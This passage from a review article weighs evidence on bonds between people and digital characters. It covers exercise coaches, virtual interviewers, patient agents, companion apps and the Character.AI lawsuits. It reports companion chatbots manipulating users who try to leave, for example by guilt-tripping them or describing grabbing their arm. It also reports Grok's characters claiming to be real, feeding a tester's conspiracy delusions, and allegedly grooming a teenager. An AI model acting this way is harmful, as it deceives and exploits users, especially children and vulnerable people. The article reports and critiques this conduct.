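| Alliance: bond, day 27 (1 to 7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Alliance: agreement on tasks, day 27 | – | 5.11 | 5.21 |
| Alliance: agreement on goals, day 27 | – | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (1 to 7) | – | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Chose the warmer goodbye, day 30 | – | 35% | 69% |
| Steps per day, days 22 to 30 | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |
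| Days a week with over 30 minutes' activity, days 22 to 30 | 5.32 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
| The same, two weeks after the conversations ended | 3.08 | 3.88 | 3.67 |

The relational behaviour raised the bond score but did not significantly raise agreement on tasks or goals, or the overall alliance score. The difference in bond on day 27 was small, about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and may not be statistically significant. Bickmore and Picard report a test statistic of 2.26, but a simple t-test on their published averages and standard deviations gives about 1.2, below the roughly 1.7 needed for significance on their one-sided test. Unless the analysis adjusted for something else, one set of figures must be wrong.

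The goodbyes are better evidence. After a month, the share of users who chose the warmer goodbye was twice as large in the group with the relational Laura as in the other group, and random assignment should have spread habitually polite people evenly between the two. Users of the relational Laura also wanted more strongly to continue with her, both at the end of the month and two weeks later. Three of them pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

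However, the relational Laura had no significant advantage over the plain one on any measure of physical activity. All three groups became more active during the month and less active afterwards. Bickmore and Picard suggested that a bond might not be enough without closer agreement on tasks and goals, or that the study had too few participants or was too short.

The researchers did find a benefit from having a coach at all. After the trial started, they discovered that many participants were already exercising for half an hour a day, so they repeated the analysis with only the 45 or so least active people. In the last week, those with either version of Laura passed the half-hour mark on 5.66 days, compared with 3.36 days for those without a character. This is a difference in health behaviour, not just opinion, but it comes from a small subgroup that the researchers chose partway through.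 It is also stronger evidence for daily conversations with a coach than for making the coach friendly.

Two weeks after the conversations stopped, 63% of those who had finished the study were exercising no more than they had at the start. The drop was steepest in the relational group. Bickmore and Picard took some encouragement from this, because an expert on health behaviour had told them that people also relapse quickly when they stop seeing a human counsellor. They proposed making the sessions gradually less frequent, but pointed out that an automated coach was so cheap that there might be no reason to stop. That would depend on users not getting bored, and a few participants said that Laura's repetitiveness had reduced their motivation to exercise within the month.

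A language-model character doesn't have to repeat itself, so Laura is dated evidence of how long people will tolerate a digital coach. The gap between liking the coach and doing the exercise is harder to blame on old technology, because people also fail to follow good advice from human trainers they like.

### A listener that nods on cue

Laura had a month to build a relationship. Jonathan Gratch and his colleagues at the University of Southern California tried to create rapport within a few minutes, using a character that said nothing. Their Rapport Agent was an animated listener whose nods and glances depended on the speaker's voice and head movements. Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, in *Virtual Rapport*, give the rules that an earlier version followed:

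| What the speaker does | What the listener does |
|---|---|
| Lowers the pitch of their voice | Nods |
| Speaks louder | Nods |
| Stumbles over words | Shifts its posture or gaze |
| Shifts posture, looks away, nods or shakes their head | Copies the movement |

A microphone picked up the speaker's voice, and software estimated its pitch every 20 milliseconds to find the points where a human listener would probably nod or murmur "uh-huh". A stereo camera tracked the speaker's head. Fixed rules had made the earlier version repetitive and robotic, so the newer one made some of its behaviour random. In the designers' example, if the character is looking straight ahead, a suitable moment in the speech triggers a nod with a probability of 0.6 and an upward glance with a probability of 0.2. The software did not analyse the meaning of the words.

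In the first experiment, staff at the researchers' institute watched a Sylvester and Tweety cartoon and described it to the head on the screen. They believed the head reproduced a human listener's movements. The Rapport Agent controlled the head for 16 of them, while the other 12 saw random head turns and changes of posture. People with the responsive listener talked for a median of about 189 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the others, and hesitated less often. Two people with the unresponsive listener said they had kept the story short because it seemed uninterested. But only about 30% of those with the responsive listener felt a connection with it, and the groups did not differ significantly on that question. The unresponsive listener never nodded, so the responsive listener's nods could have made the difference regardless of their timing.

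In *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007) addressed that problem by giving some speakers a listener that replayed the nods another speaker had received. The movements were the same, but they came at the wrong moments. Other speakers had the properly timed listener, a figure that copied a real listener's head movements, or a person sitting in front of them. This time the speakers were retelling clips from a training video on sexual harassment.

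On a rapport questionnaire scored from 0 to 8, the human listener averaged 5.53, the well-timed character 5.04, the mistimed one 4.79 and the figure with copied movements 4.46. Only the difference between the highest and lowest scores was significant. Gratch and his colleagues concluded that the well-timed character was as good as a person at creating rapport. But an experiment with 20 to 24 speakers in a group can easily miss a real difference. Speakers did rate the character less trustworthy than the person (3.65 versus 4.89, on a scale from 0 to 7).

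The evidence that timing matters comes from 12 matched pairs of speakers. Those with the mistimed listener used about twice as many "ums" and similar fillers (15.75 versus 8.00). They also spoke more, averaging 459 words compared with 299. In the cartoon experiment, the researchers had treated a longer story as a sign of engagement, and by that standard the mistimed listener did better. Fewer hesitations are therefore the more consistent benefit of good timing across the two experiments. In both, the researchers told speakers that the figure stood for a real person, so the results show that nods can make talking easier, but not that people form a bond with what they know is software.

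### Confiding in Ellie

Patients often hide things from doctors, which can lead to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Long before virtual characters existed, researchers found that people admit more on a computer form than in an interview, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour. Even in face-to-face interviews, people answer more honestly if they can write their replies down and seal them in an envelope, so that nobody is judging them at that moment, even though somebody will read the answers later.

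A form offers privacy but no warmth. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer*, thought that a virtual interviewer could offer both. To test the privacy part, they told some participants that the interviewer, Ellie, was automated and others that a person controlled her. They told the second group that Ellie was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether software or a hidden person really controlled her. Ellie asked everyone similar questions aloud, starting with easy ones about where they came from, then asking about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finishing with happier subjects such as what they were most proud of.

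The 77 people who believed that Ellie was automated were less afraid of being judged than the 77 who believed that a person was in control, with average scores of 16.54 and 18.61. They also scored lower on a questionnaire that detects attempts to make a good impression, averaging 56.29 against 59.76. Whether a person or software was really in control made no difference to either score. Participants did find Ellie easier to use when a person was secretly in control, probably because the software made more mistakes.

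Both effects are between 0.3 and 0.4 of a standard deviation when calculated from the published averages and standard errors. That is fairly small, although the paper reports 0.75 for the effect on participants' fear of being judged. The researchers also excluded 85 of their original 239 participants, mostly people who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled Ellie. Those people may have differed from the rest, so the two groups were no longer strictly random.

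These scores are also self-reports of how people felt. In a version for the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, Lucas and colleagues looked at the interviews themselves and found that people who believed Ellie was automated disclosed more sensitive information when answering open-ended questions. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* presented the result as a way to give doctors more complete information. Lucas told USC Today that people will admit different things in person than they will anonymously.

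That explanation relies more on privacy than on a bond with the character. Everyone in the experiment met the same sympathetic character, Ellie. Without an unsympathetic character or a written form for comparison, the experiment cannot show whether her warmth had any effect beyond that of privacy. One participant was glad to have "someone listen to me non-judgmentally", which sounds like a bond, but another said only that a human being would have been judgmental.

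Other comparisons have mixed results. Kang and Gratch (2014) describe an earlier study of theirs in which people talked about themselves more to virtual figures than to real people over a computer link, although the researchers had described the figures as avatars. *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers* (Faust and Artstein) compared screening interviews by a person with interviews by an animated character that a person controlled. People talked much less to the character and produced twice as many "ums" and other filled pauses. People might therefore be more willing to confide in a character but still say less to it.

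The effect may also wear off. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues cite work by Laura Vardoulakis in which patients who talked with a virtual character gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves over time, while patients who used a text system gave less flattering ones. If a growing bond makes people care what the character thinks of them, it could undo the advantage of confiding in a machine.

Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, tested the virtual interviewer with military personnel who might have post-traumatic stress disorder and had a strong reason not to disclose it. One of their two studies involved 29 people on active duty and included both the official post-deployment health assessment and an anonymous version of it. The anonymous version is a useful comparison because it offers privacy without a character. According to Open Minds' *Virtual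 Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder*, the virtual interviewer helped people disclose their symptoms. A sample of 29 is small, and disclosure improves health only if it leads to treatment.

### Results with patients

Hospitals and clinics have tried many characters of this kind, nearly all of them before language models were common. *Computer-Controlled Virtual Humans in Patient-Facing Systems* (Chattopadhyay, 2020) reviewed 53 articles and pooled the results of 26 randomised comparisons between a virtual human and an alternative without one. The average benefit was 0.17 of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.29. The effect is probably real, but it is below the usual threshold for a small effect. The average also combines health and wellbeing with attitudes towards them, so it does not mean that patients' health improved by that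 amount. It also does not isolate the effect of a bond, because the control groups had no virtual human.

Coaching for a healthy lifestyle is the closest to Laura's job. *Developing Embodied Conversational Agents for Coaching People in a Healthy Lifestyle* (Kramer, ter Stal and colleagues, 2020) reviews 20 studies, which typically lasted about eight weeks. Seven of the 15 that compared effects on behaviour, knowledge or motivation favoured the character. The evidence that people come back more often was somewhat stronger, with usage logs favouring the character in four of five comparisons. Results for physical activity and other behaviour seemed to depend on how they were measured. Questionnaires favoured the character in all three comparisons but pedometers in only two of five, perhaps because users who like the coach report a little more walking than a pedometer records.

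The 20 studies in that review came from the United States and the Netherlands, and Bickmore was an author of all but one of the American ones. None described a character in routine use. The evidence therefore comes largely from the people who designed these systems. This is normal in a young field, but independent trials are still needed.

*An Embodied Conversational Agent in an eHealth Self-management Intervention* (ter Stal, Sloots and colleagues, 2021) summarises a study of one of the better-known characters, a virtual discharge nurse for hospital patients. Once a day, the nurse talked with patients at their bedside about their diagnosis and how to look after themselves at home. Just before discharge, it went through their medication and follow-up appointments. Patients who thought the nurse was similar to them liked and trusted it more, had a stronger working alliance with it and were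 keener to continue. These are correlations between questionnaire ratings, and patients might well have rated the nurse as more similar because they liked it. The ratings also do not show whether anyone took their pills correctly or stayed out of hospital.

ter Stal and colleagues used a similar idea in their own character, Sylvia, for people with both chronic lung disease and heart failure. They gave Sylvia mild asthma so that patients could identify with it. Sylvia appeared as a drawing in the corner of a tablet app and communicated in text, moving its mouth as if speaking. It reminded patients to record their symptoms and gave feedback on how they used their inhalers. For small talk it had a sort of soap opera about its husband, child, neighbour and dog, in seven episodes that unlocked one day at a time. The designers hoped that curiosity about the story would bring patients back to the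 app.

Eleven patients, with a median age of 70, had the app for about four months. Only one finished the soap opera. After three weeks, patients said they were less likely to follow Sylvia's advice than they had been at the start. They had seen only a picture of a hypothetical coach when first asked, so their initial answers reflected expectations rather than experience. In interviews, patients described Sylvia's messages as impersonal and its feedback as inappropriate. Advice that doesn't fit the patient can apparently damage trust faster than a character's stories can build it. The study had so few patients and no comparison group, so it is more useful as a warning to designers than as a measure of what characters can do.

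Supporters of bonding find companionship for isolated older people especially appealing because the relationship is itself the benefit. They have also hoped that older users would find a face-to-face format familiar. Chattopadhyay's review covers one character that researchers designed to relieve older adults' isolation, which could respond to how near the user was. None of the controlled comparisons she pooled included this character, so the average benefit does not reflect its effects. Studies of companion apps, mostly text-based, have since tested effects on loneliness more directly.

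Characters for people with dementia are at a similar stage. *Embodied Conversational Agents for Patients With Dementia* (Rampioni, Stara and colleagues, 2021) found only seven studies. In one from Japan, eight people with mild Alzheimer's disease talked with an animated face that looked like a five-year-old grandchild. It nodded and made sounds of acknowledgement while they talked, and asked the next question when the software detected that they had stopped. All eight held a conversation with it and enjoyed it. For someone who spends much of the day alone, an enjoyable conversation has value even if no symptom improves. But the review found no proof that these characters are effective, and enjoying one conversation in a hospital is very different from having a companion at home.

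A more recent example is Terabot, a virtual therapist from Warsaw for people with schizophrenia. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* (Stefaniak, Gabor-Siatkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 35 hospital patients whose condition was stable. Terabot spoke Polish and led short exercises for coping with anger, shame and fear, such as breathing, relaxation and seeing a situation differently. Its designers wanted to reduce the load on staff and eventually let patients practise whenever they liked. During the study, though, a facilitator stayed in the room to help with technical problems and explain the tasks.

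Terabot is part of a wider effort to treat psychosis through conversation with a digital figure. In avatar therapy, patients talk with a digital representation of the voice that distresses them, and Stefaniak and colleagues cite studies in which hallucinations became less frequent and less upsetting. This is a more impressive health outcome than most in this field. But a therapist speaks through the figure, so its success is weak evidence about bonds with software.

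The Terabot study mainly tested whether patients would accept the system. The 32 who completed the survey were generally positive about its clear speech, friendly appearance and exercises, but gave it only moderate scores for empathy and emotional understanding. Without a control group, the study could not show whether Terabot improved anyone's symptoms. Patients complained that it froze and stuttered, that its conversation was rigid and that the exercises were not personal enough. The results appeared in 2026, but the sessions took place between April 2022 and August 2023 with a system trained on sample dialogues, so a newer language model might well make the conversation less rigid. Stefaniak and colleagues think controlled trials are still needed to find out whether Terabot works and whether it can form a stronger therapeutic alliance.

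## The case that these bonds are a hazard

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, came to reject the idea, held by some psychiatrists, that a program like his could treat patients. The best-known version, from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist through typed text. It looked for keywords in the user's message, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and returned the result as a question or remark. "My brother ignores me" could come back as "Your brother ignores you?" If the program found no keyword, it replied with a phrase such as "Please go on."

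In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, started typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations with it overnight, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that short contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He also argued that therapy requires understanding from another human being, so computers should not provide it, even if they could do so well.

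The anecdotes are weak evidence of delusion, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary is listening. But Weizenbaum's argument about therapy would hold even if every user understood how the program worked.

Critics of today's companion characters make four claims: that the characters mislead users into believing they are talking to a mind, when there may not be one; that their effortless company displaces human relationships; that providers can exploit users' attachment to get their time, money or data; and that providers can change or end a character at will. Each claim needs its own evidence.

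### Simulated care

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, developed Weizenbaum's worry into a broader argument about simulated care. Much of the evidence in her book *Alone Together* (2011) concerns physical robots. In one scene, an elderly woman who was upset about her son stroked and comforted Paro, a furry robot seal, and seemed to take comfort from it. This troubled Turkle because the seal could not understand a mother's grief. She accepts that people usually know they are dealing with a machine, but she worries that they come to treat the performance of care as good enough, especially for old people whom nobody has time to listen to.

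Current characters perform care much more explicitly than Paro. Ani, the animated anime woman in xAI's Grok app, told a returning reviewer that time moved slowly when he was away, according to Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature*. A language model produces nothing between messages unless other software prompts it, so Ani had not been waiting for him. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok's companions between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the characters claimed to be "real" and to think about users who were away.

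Such lines are false or at least unsupported, but it is less clear that they mislead adults. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, American adults rated language models' emotional capacities very low, even after watching a video that presented the models as companions. Users can also enjoy a line without believing it, as theatre audiences do. The claim that these lines mislead users is more convincing for children and people who already have trouble judging what is real. When one of Common Sense Media's testers described hearing voices, Grok responded with an elaborate theory about government surveillance and did not suggest getting help.

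Deception is one of the most common objections in the ethical literature. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) examined 22 works on humanlike chatbots and similar agents, along with earlier reviews. The objections include false beliefs, excessive reliance on the system's advice, and relationships that benefit the provider and harm the user. But Ferrario and colleagues found little empirical work linking the effects of humanlike features to specific recommendations for designers or governments. In one earlier review they discuss, on AI used as a therapist, about a quarter of the articles raised deception, and about a fifth of those did not elaborate. The number of authors who raise an objection is therefore a poor guide to how often the harm occurs.

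### Company without effort

Turkle also argued that machines offer "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". A friend gets tired, disagrees, forgets things and sometimes needs help. Mara, the imaginary companion-app user, never has to do anything for her character, and she can close the app when it bores her. Turkle feared that people used to such company would lose patience with other people. They might turn to a machine at first because it was better than nothing and later come to prefer it.

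In Common Sense Media's tests, Grok's companions were possessive and presented themselves as more understanding and trustworthy than users' real friends. One agreed at once when a tester asked to talk all night. Grok also endorsed the idea that a tester's friends were government plants and that "real bonds" existed only between "two awake minds like us". The testers were looking for problems, and their results do not show how often ordinary users encounter this behavior or whether users who encounter it see less of their friends.

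People spend enough time on these apps that they could plausibly displace time with other people. Megan Garcia, whose son used the companion service Character.AI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the service's users reportedly averaged more than two hours a day. But those hours might come from television or sleep, and people with few friends have less company to displace. Only studies that follow users for weeks or months can show what the apps replace.

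### How Ani's affection score works

Ani has a moving body and a voice, and users can talk or type to it. The app also assigns the relationship a level, which, according to Common Sense Media, rises as users spend time talking with the character and do things it "likes". Using the app on consecutive days builds a "streak", which unlocks clothing for the character.

CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, a software company's tips page based partly on user reports, recommends playful remarks, open-ended questions and talk about dogs. It says that orders or explicit talk early on may lower the score or limit Ani's replies. At level 5, the highest, users unlock a sexual mode in which Ani wears a sheer black outfit.

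A user who wants sexual content therefore has to keep up a friendly conversation first. The time already spent becomes a reason not to stop, since someone who quits at level 4 gives up just before the reward. The app also sends notifications inviting users to continue, sometimes in the middle of a sexual scenario, and charges for full access. The score makes further warmth and sexual content depend on continued use, but new users get plenty of flirting from the start. Ani called the Tom's Guide reviewer its "favorite person" as soon as he opened the app.

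Companies also decide how their characters behave. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* reported that Grok's website had revealed the written instructions for Ani and other characters. One persona's instructions told it to be a "crazy conspiracist". A company can specify an affectionate manner in the same way.

Laura, the MIT exercise coach, was meant to bond with users to support their health, whereas Ani's score has no such purpose and mostly rewards spending more time with Ani, which helps explain the critics' concern. Common Sense Media concluded that these features create dependency, but it tested the app and did not measure the features' effect on real users. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by randomly hiding the score from some users.

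### Replies to a goodbye

There is better evidence about a different way of keeping users. When people say goodbye to a companion app before closing it, the app can use its reply to hold them back. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found such farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot and about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. Farewells were more frequent in longer conversations.

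The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six widely used apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged each reply, counting it as manipulative if it made the user feel guilty for leaving, offered a reason to stay, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or claimed to prevent the user from going.

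PolyBuzz had the highest share of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, which suggests that companion apps can operate without them. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps (37.4%), and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

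The figure also depends on what counts as manipulation. In the most common type, about 128 of the 374 manipulative replies, the character suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A human friend might say "You're leaving already?" and mean it kindly. If those replies were not counted as manipulative, the share for the five apps would still be about a quarter. In the most extreme type, about 5% of all replies from the five apps, the character acted as if it could physically stop the user or refuse permission to leave.

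De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a text chatbot they knew was an AI. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six randomly assigned replies, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
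| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Describes grabbing the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Wants "to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is in the number of messages, and the baseline was close to zero because at least three quarters of those who got the neutral goodbye sent no further message. The most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. That reply offered to say one more thing, which invites a question, so it had an advantage over the neutral "Goodbye and take care", which closes the conversation.

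The hint of something more to say kept people talking mainly by making them curious, and the other replies did so partly by making them angry. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". This fits Reeves and Nass's finding that people are polite to computers, and it shows how a provider could profit from that politeness.

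However, the effect did not require a bond. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. Stronger attachment might make guilt more effective, but this study could not test that because 15 minutes is too short to become attached to a chatbot.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a vignette study in which 1,137 people considered a short exchange with a fictional app. Participants rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the character grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the "one more thing" reply. That reply, the most effective tactic, therefore seems to carry the least risk of driving customers away.

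The researchers did not record whether the apps showed a face or body. Replika has an animated figure, but the audit covered only the words of the replies, and the experiments used text. A character that looks hurt when the user leaves might keep people in the conversation longer, or it might annoy them sooner. The researchers also did not establish why the apps reply this way. Developers may have instructed the models to do so, or the models may have learned it in training.

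### A companion with an owner

The company that runs Mara's character can change it overnight without giving her any say. When Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, for example, some users reacted with something like grief. A human friend can also change or leave, but a company can alter thousands of relationships at once, for reasons such as cost, law or a new business plan.

Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 was a more drastic example for users. The company had revenue problems and faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In early December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the service. The sale includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026).

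In its statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI objects to reports that it is selling data to a data buyer. The company says that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards. Accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

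For attached users, a sale that keeps the character running is probably better than a shutdown, but it also gives the new owner what they told the character. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported on an earlier agreement with the same buyer, under which the chats would move without users' further consent and existing privacy promises would end when the sale closed. Weizenbaum's colleagues objected when he suggested looking at one night's conversations.

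### The lawsuits over Character.AI

The most serious accusations against companion services concern the deaths of children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

*Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), given to the Senate subcommittee, combines the claims about deception, displacement and exploitation. Garcia alleged that chatbots manipulated and sexually groomed her son, and that one posed as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist and urged him to "come home" to it. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to someone who could help. She also accused the company of designing its product to replace children's human relationships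 and keep them online.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, but at that stage she had to assume that Garcia's account was accurate. The rest of this history comes from *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by the app maker Veisund. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In October, Garcia and the families in three other suits against the company, including the parents of a 13-year-old in Colorado, permanently dropped their cases. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

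The settlements neither establish that the characters caused any death nor clear the company. A single case cannot show what would have happened without the app. Troubled teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion, and a service with millions of users will have some who die by suicide whatever it does. But a character that responds badly to a child in crisis is dangerous even if it did not cause the crisis.

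Garcia also claimed that the company had used her son's personal data to hold his attention and so obtain more data for its models. Conway let this claim proceed too. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that almost every business keeps customer data and uses it to encourage customers to return. That may be a good legal objection, but it doesn't address the critics' moral point that few businesses collect the data through a chatbot that acts as a teenager's girlfriend.

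These cases are only indirect evidence about embodied characters. Character.AI offers voices, but its characters are mainly text, and Goldman describes Setzer's exchanges as a text-based conversation. If Garcia's account is right, a bond can become dangerous without an animated face or body, but the cases cannot show whether having one would have made things worse.

### Adult choice, fiction and pets

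Defenders of companion characters reply that adults know what they are choosing. They argue that people who download Ani understand she isn't a real woman, and that people have long cried over characters in novels and confided in their dogs. On this view, stopping an adult from having such a companion is as paternalistic as taking away a romance novel. Ferrario and colleagues also found authors who argue that humanlike agents can support users' autonomy and wellbeing, and help people form an identity or recover from trauma.

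Character.AI's lawyers made a similar argument in court. Courthouse News reported that they compared Garcia's suit to earlier ones that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. Goldman also points to an Illinois court that rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive. The judges there thought "addictive" seemed to mean engaging.

Critics answer that a novel doesn't adapt to its readers or plead with them to keep reading, and its author never learns what they were thinking. A dog responds to its owner, but it has its own feelings and needs, and no company adjusts its affection to increase revenue. The comparison with games is harder to dismiss because many games already use streaks and locked rewards, but Ani goes further by making affection the reward.

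People respond socially to a character even when they know it is software. Weizenbaum's secretary knew what ELIZA was, and De Freitas's participants knew that Jessie was an AI. Users also cannot consent in any detail to instructions they have never seen or to a company's future owner. The argument that adults can choose for themselves does not cover children. Common Sense Media found that Grok's website did not check ages and that the app accepted whatever date of birth the user entered.

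This answer is strongest against particular products, and it gives little reason to object to an app like Flourish, at least in how it says goodbye, or to a coach like Laura. Weizenbaum and Turkle would still object to an honest, free and well-run companion, because they think care should come from someone who can understand what the other person is going through. Experiments can show whether such a companion makes people less lonely, but they cannot settle whether its users are missing something important.

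## Do people treat a digital character as they treat a person?

Hopes and fears about coaching and companion characters both rest on the assumption that people respond to software much as they respond to each other. If human cues trigger social habits, as Nass and his colleagues argued, people should respond nearly alike to a program and a person that behave alike. If the response depends on what users believe about their partner, they should respond less socially to one they know is a machine. Individual experiments have supported each view, but many were small, so pooled results are a better test.

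### Matched partners in 146 studies

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, pooled 146 studies in which adults interacted one-to-one with either a person or an artificial partner, called an agent. They included a study only if both partners had the same role and performed equally well, though their looks and voices could differ. Otherwise, a low score for the agent might only mean that it did its job badly. In one study, participants gave an impromptu speech and received feedback from a robot or a human evaluator. Both evaluators followed the same script, the researchers matched their heights, and the human practised matching the robot's pace.

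The agents included robots, on-screen characters, chatbots without a body, and machines that participants only read about. The reviewers sorted people's responses into 23 types and pooled each type separately. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations (Hedges' g). A negative number means a lower score for the agent.

| Response | g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
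| Attributing agency (seeing the partner as acting on its own intentions) | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Attributing responsibility | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
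| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Trust, as reported | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Trust, as shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

People were less generous to agents than to humans and thought less of agents, but they confided in and relied on both about equally.

The gap in agency is the least surprising, since participants may be right that a program acts less on its own intentions than a person does. The gap also varied a lot with the setting. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same review, reports a gap of −1.25 in the four studies where people met their partner face to face and −0.37 in the seven where they communicated through a computer. The average of −0.71 therefore probably overstates the gap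 for a character on a screen.

Generosity is harder to explain with the habit theory. Many of these experiments use economic games such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a partner who has no say. People practise sharing at least as much as politeness, so out of habit they should have shared about equally with both kinds of partner. They gave agents less, as one would expect if they considered that a program has no use for money. The habit does not disappear entirely, though. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments with Cyberball, a computer ball-tossing game in which players leave someone out. Participants tried to make it up to an excluded agent, but less than they did for an excluded human.

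The results for self-disclosure and trust favour the habit theory. Under the threshold model, belief should matter most for deliberate responses, and people usually think before they confide in someone or risk money on them. But an average near zero can also come from two effects that cancel out. Studies of the virtual interviewer Ellie suggest that people may fear a machine's judgement less but also find less to say to it. People may also trust an agent for the same reason they trust a calculator, in which case the trust would not be social.

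Appearance mattered for likeability. In the 17 studies where the agent and the human looked different, people liked the agent less than the human (−0.54). In the 11 where they looked the same, the difference was close to zero (−0.06), even though participants still believed that one was a machine. The gap in perceived competence also shrank, from −0.61 to −0.17. This supports the view that cues matter more than beliefs, at least for first impressions, but the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways too.

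Zhou and colleagues conclude that the evidence partly supports both theories. In their interpretation, people value a capable agent's usefulness about as much as a human's, but value the agent less for its own sake. The review provides little evidence about the three-factor theory, which predicts that lonely people and people who know little about machines will see machines as more human, because the reviewers didn't compare participants by loneliness or technical knowledge. They did compare them by age, sex and location, but none of these reliably changed the gaps.

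### What a difference of 0.65 looks like

Suppose players in a dictator game have £10 each and give a human partner £4 on average, with a standard deviation of £2. A g of −0.65 then means that the average gift to an agent is £2.70, which is £1.30 (0.65 × £2) lower.

If the gifts in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, we can calculate how much the groups overlap. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average.

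- Share of the human-partner group who give more than the average gift to an agent: Φ(0.65) ≈ 74%
- Overlap between the two curves: 2 × Φ(−0.65 / 2) ≈ 75%
- Chance that a random player with a human partner gives more than a random player with an agent: Φ(0.65 / √2) ≈ 68%

If the groups did not differ, these figures would be 50%, 100% and 50%. A g of −0.65 is a clear difference between averages, and results were fairly consistent across the nine studies. But in about one random pair in three, the player facing the agent is more generous than the player facing a person, so a single gift does not reliably show which of the two the giver faced. For self-disclosure, where g is 0.03, the two curves overlap by about 99%.

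### Imagined encounters and live ones

Some of the pooled studies used vignettes, so participants only imagined the encounter. This made a large difference to ratings of what Zhou and colleagues call relational qualities, which include rapport, empathy, responsiveness and the partner's apparent commitment to meeting a customer's needs.

| Type of encounter | g for relational qualities | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
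|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | −0.71 | −1.20 to −0.22 | 5 |
| Live | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 | 12 |

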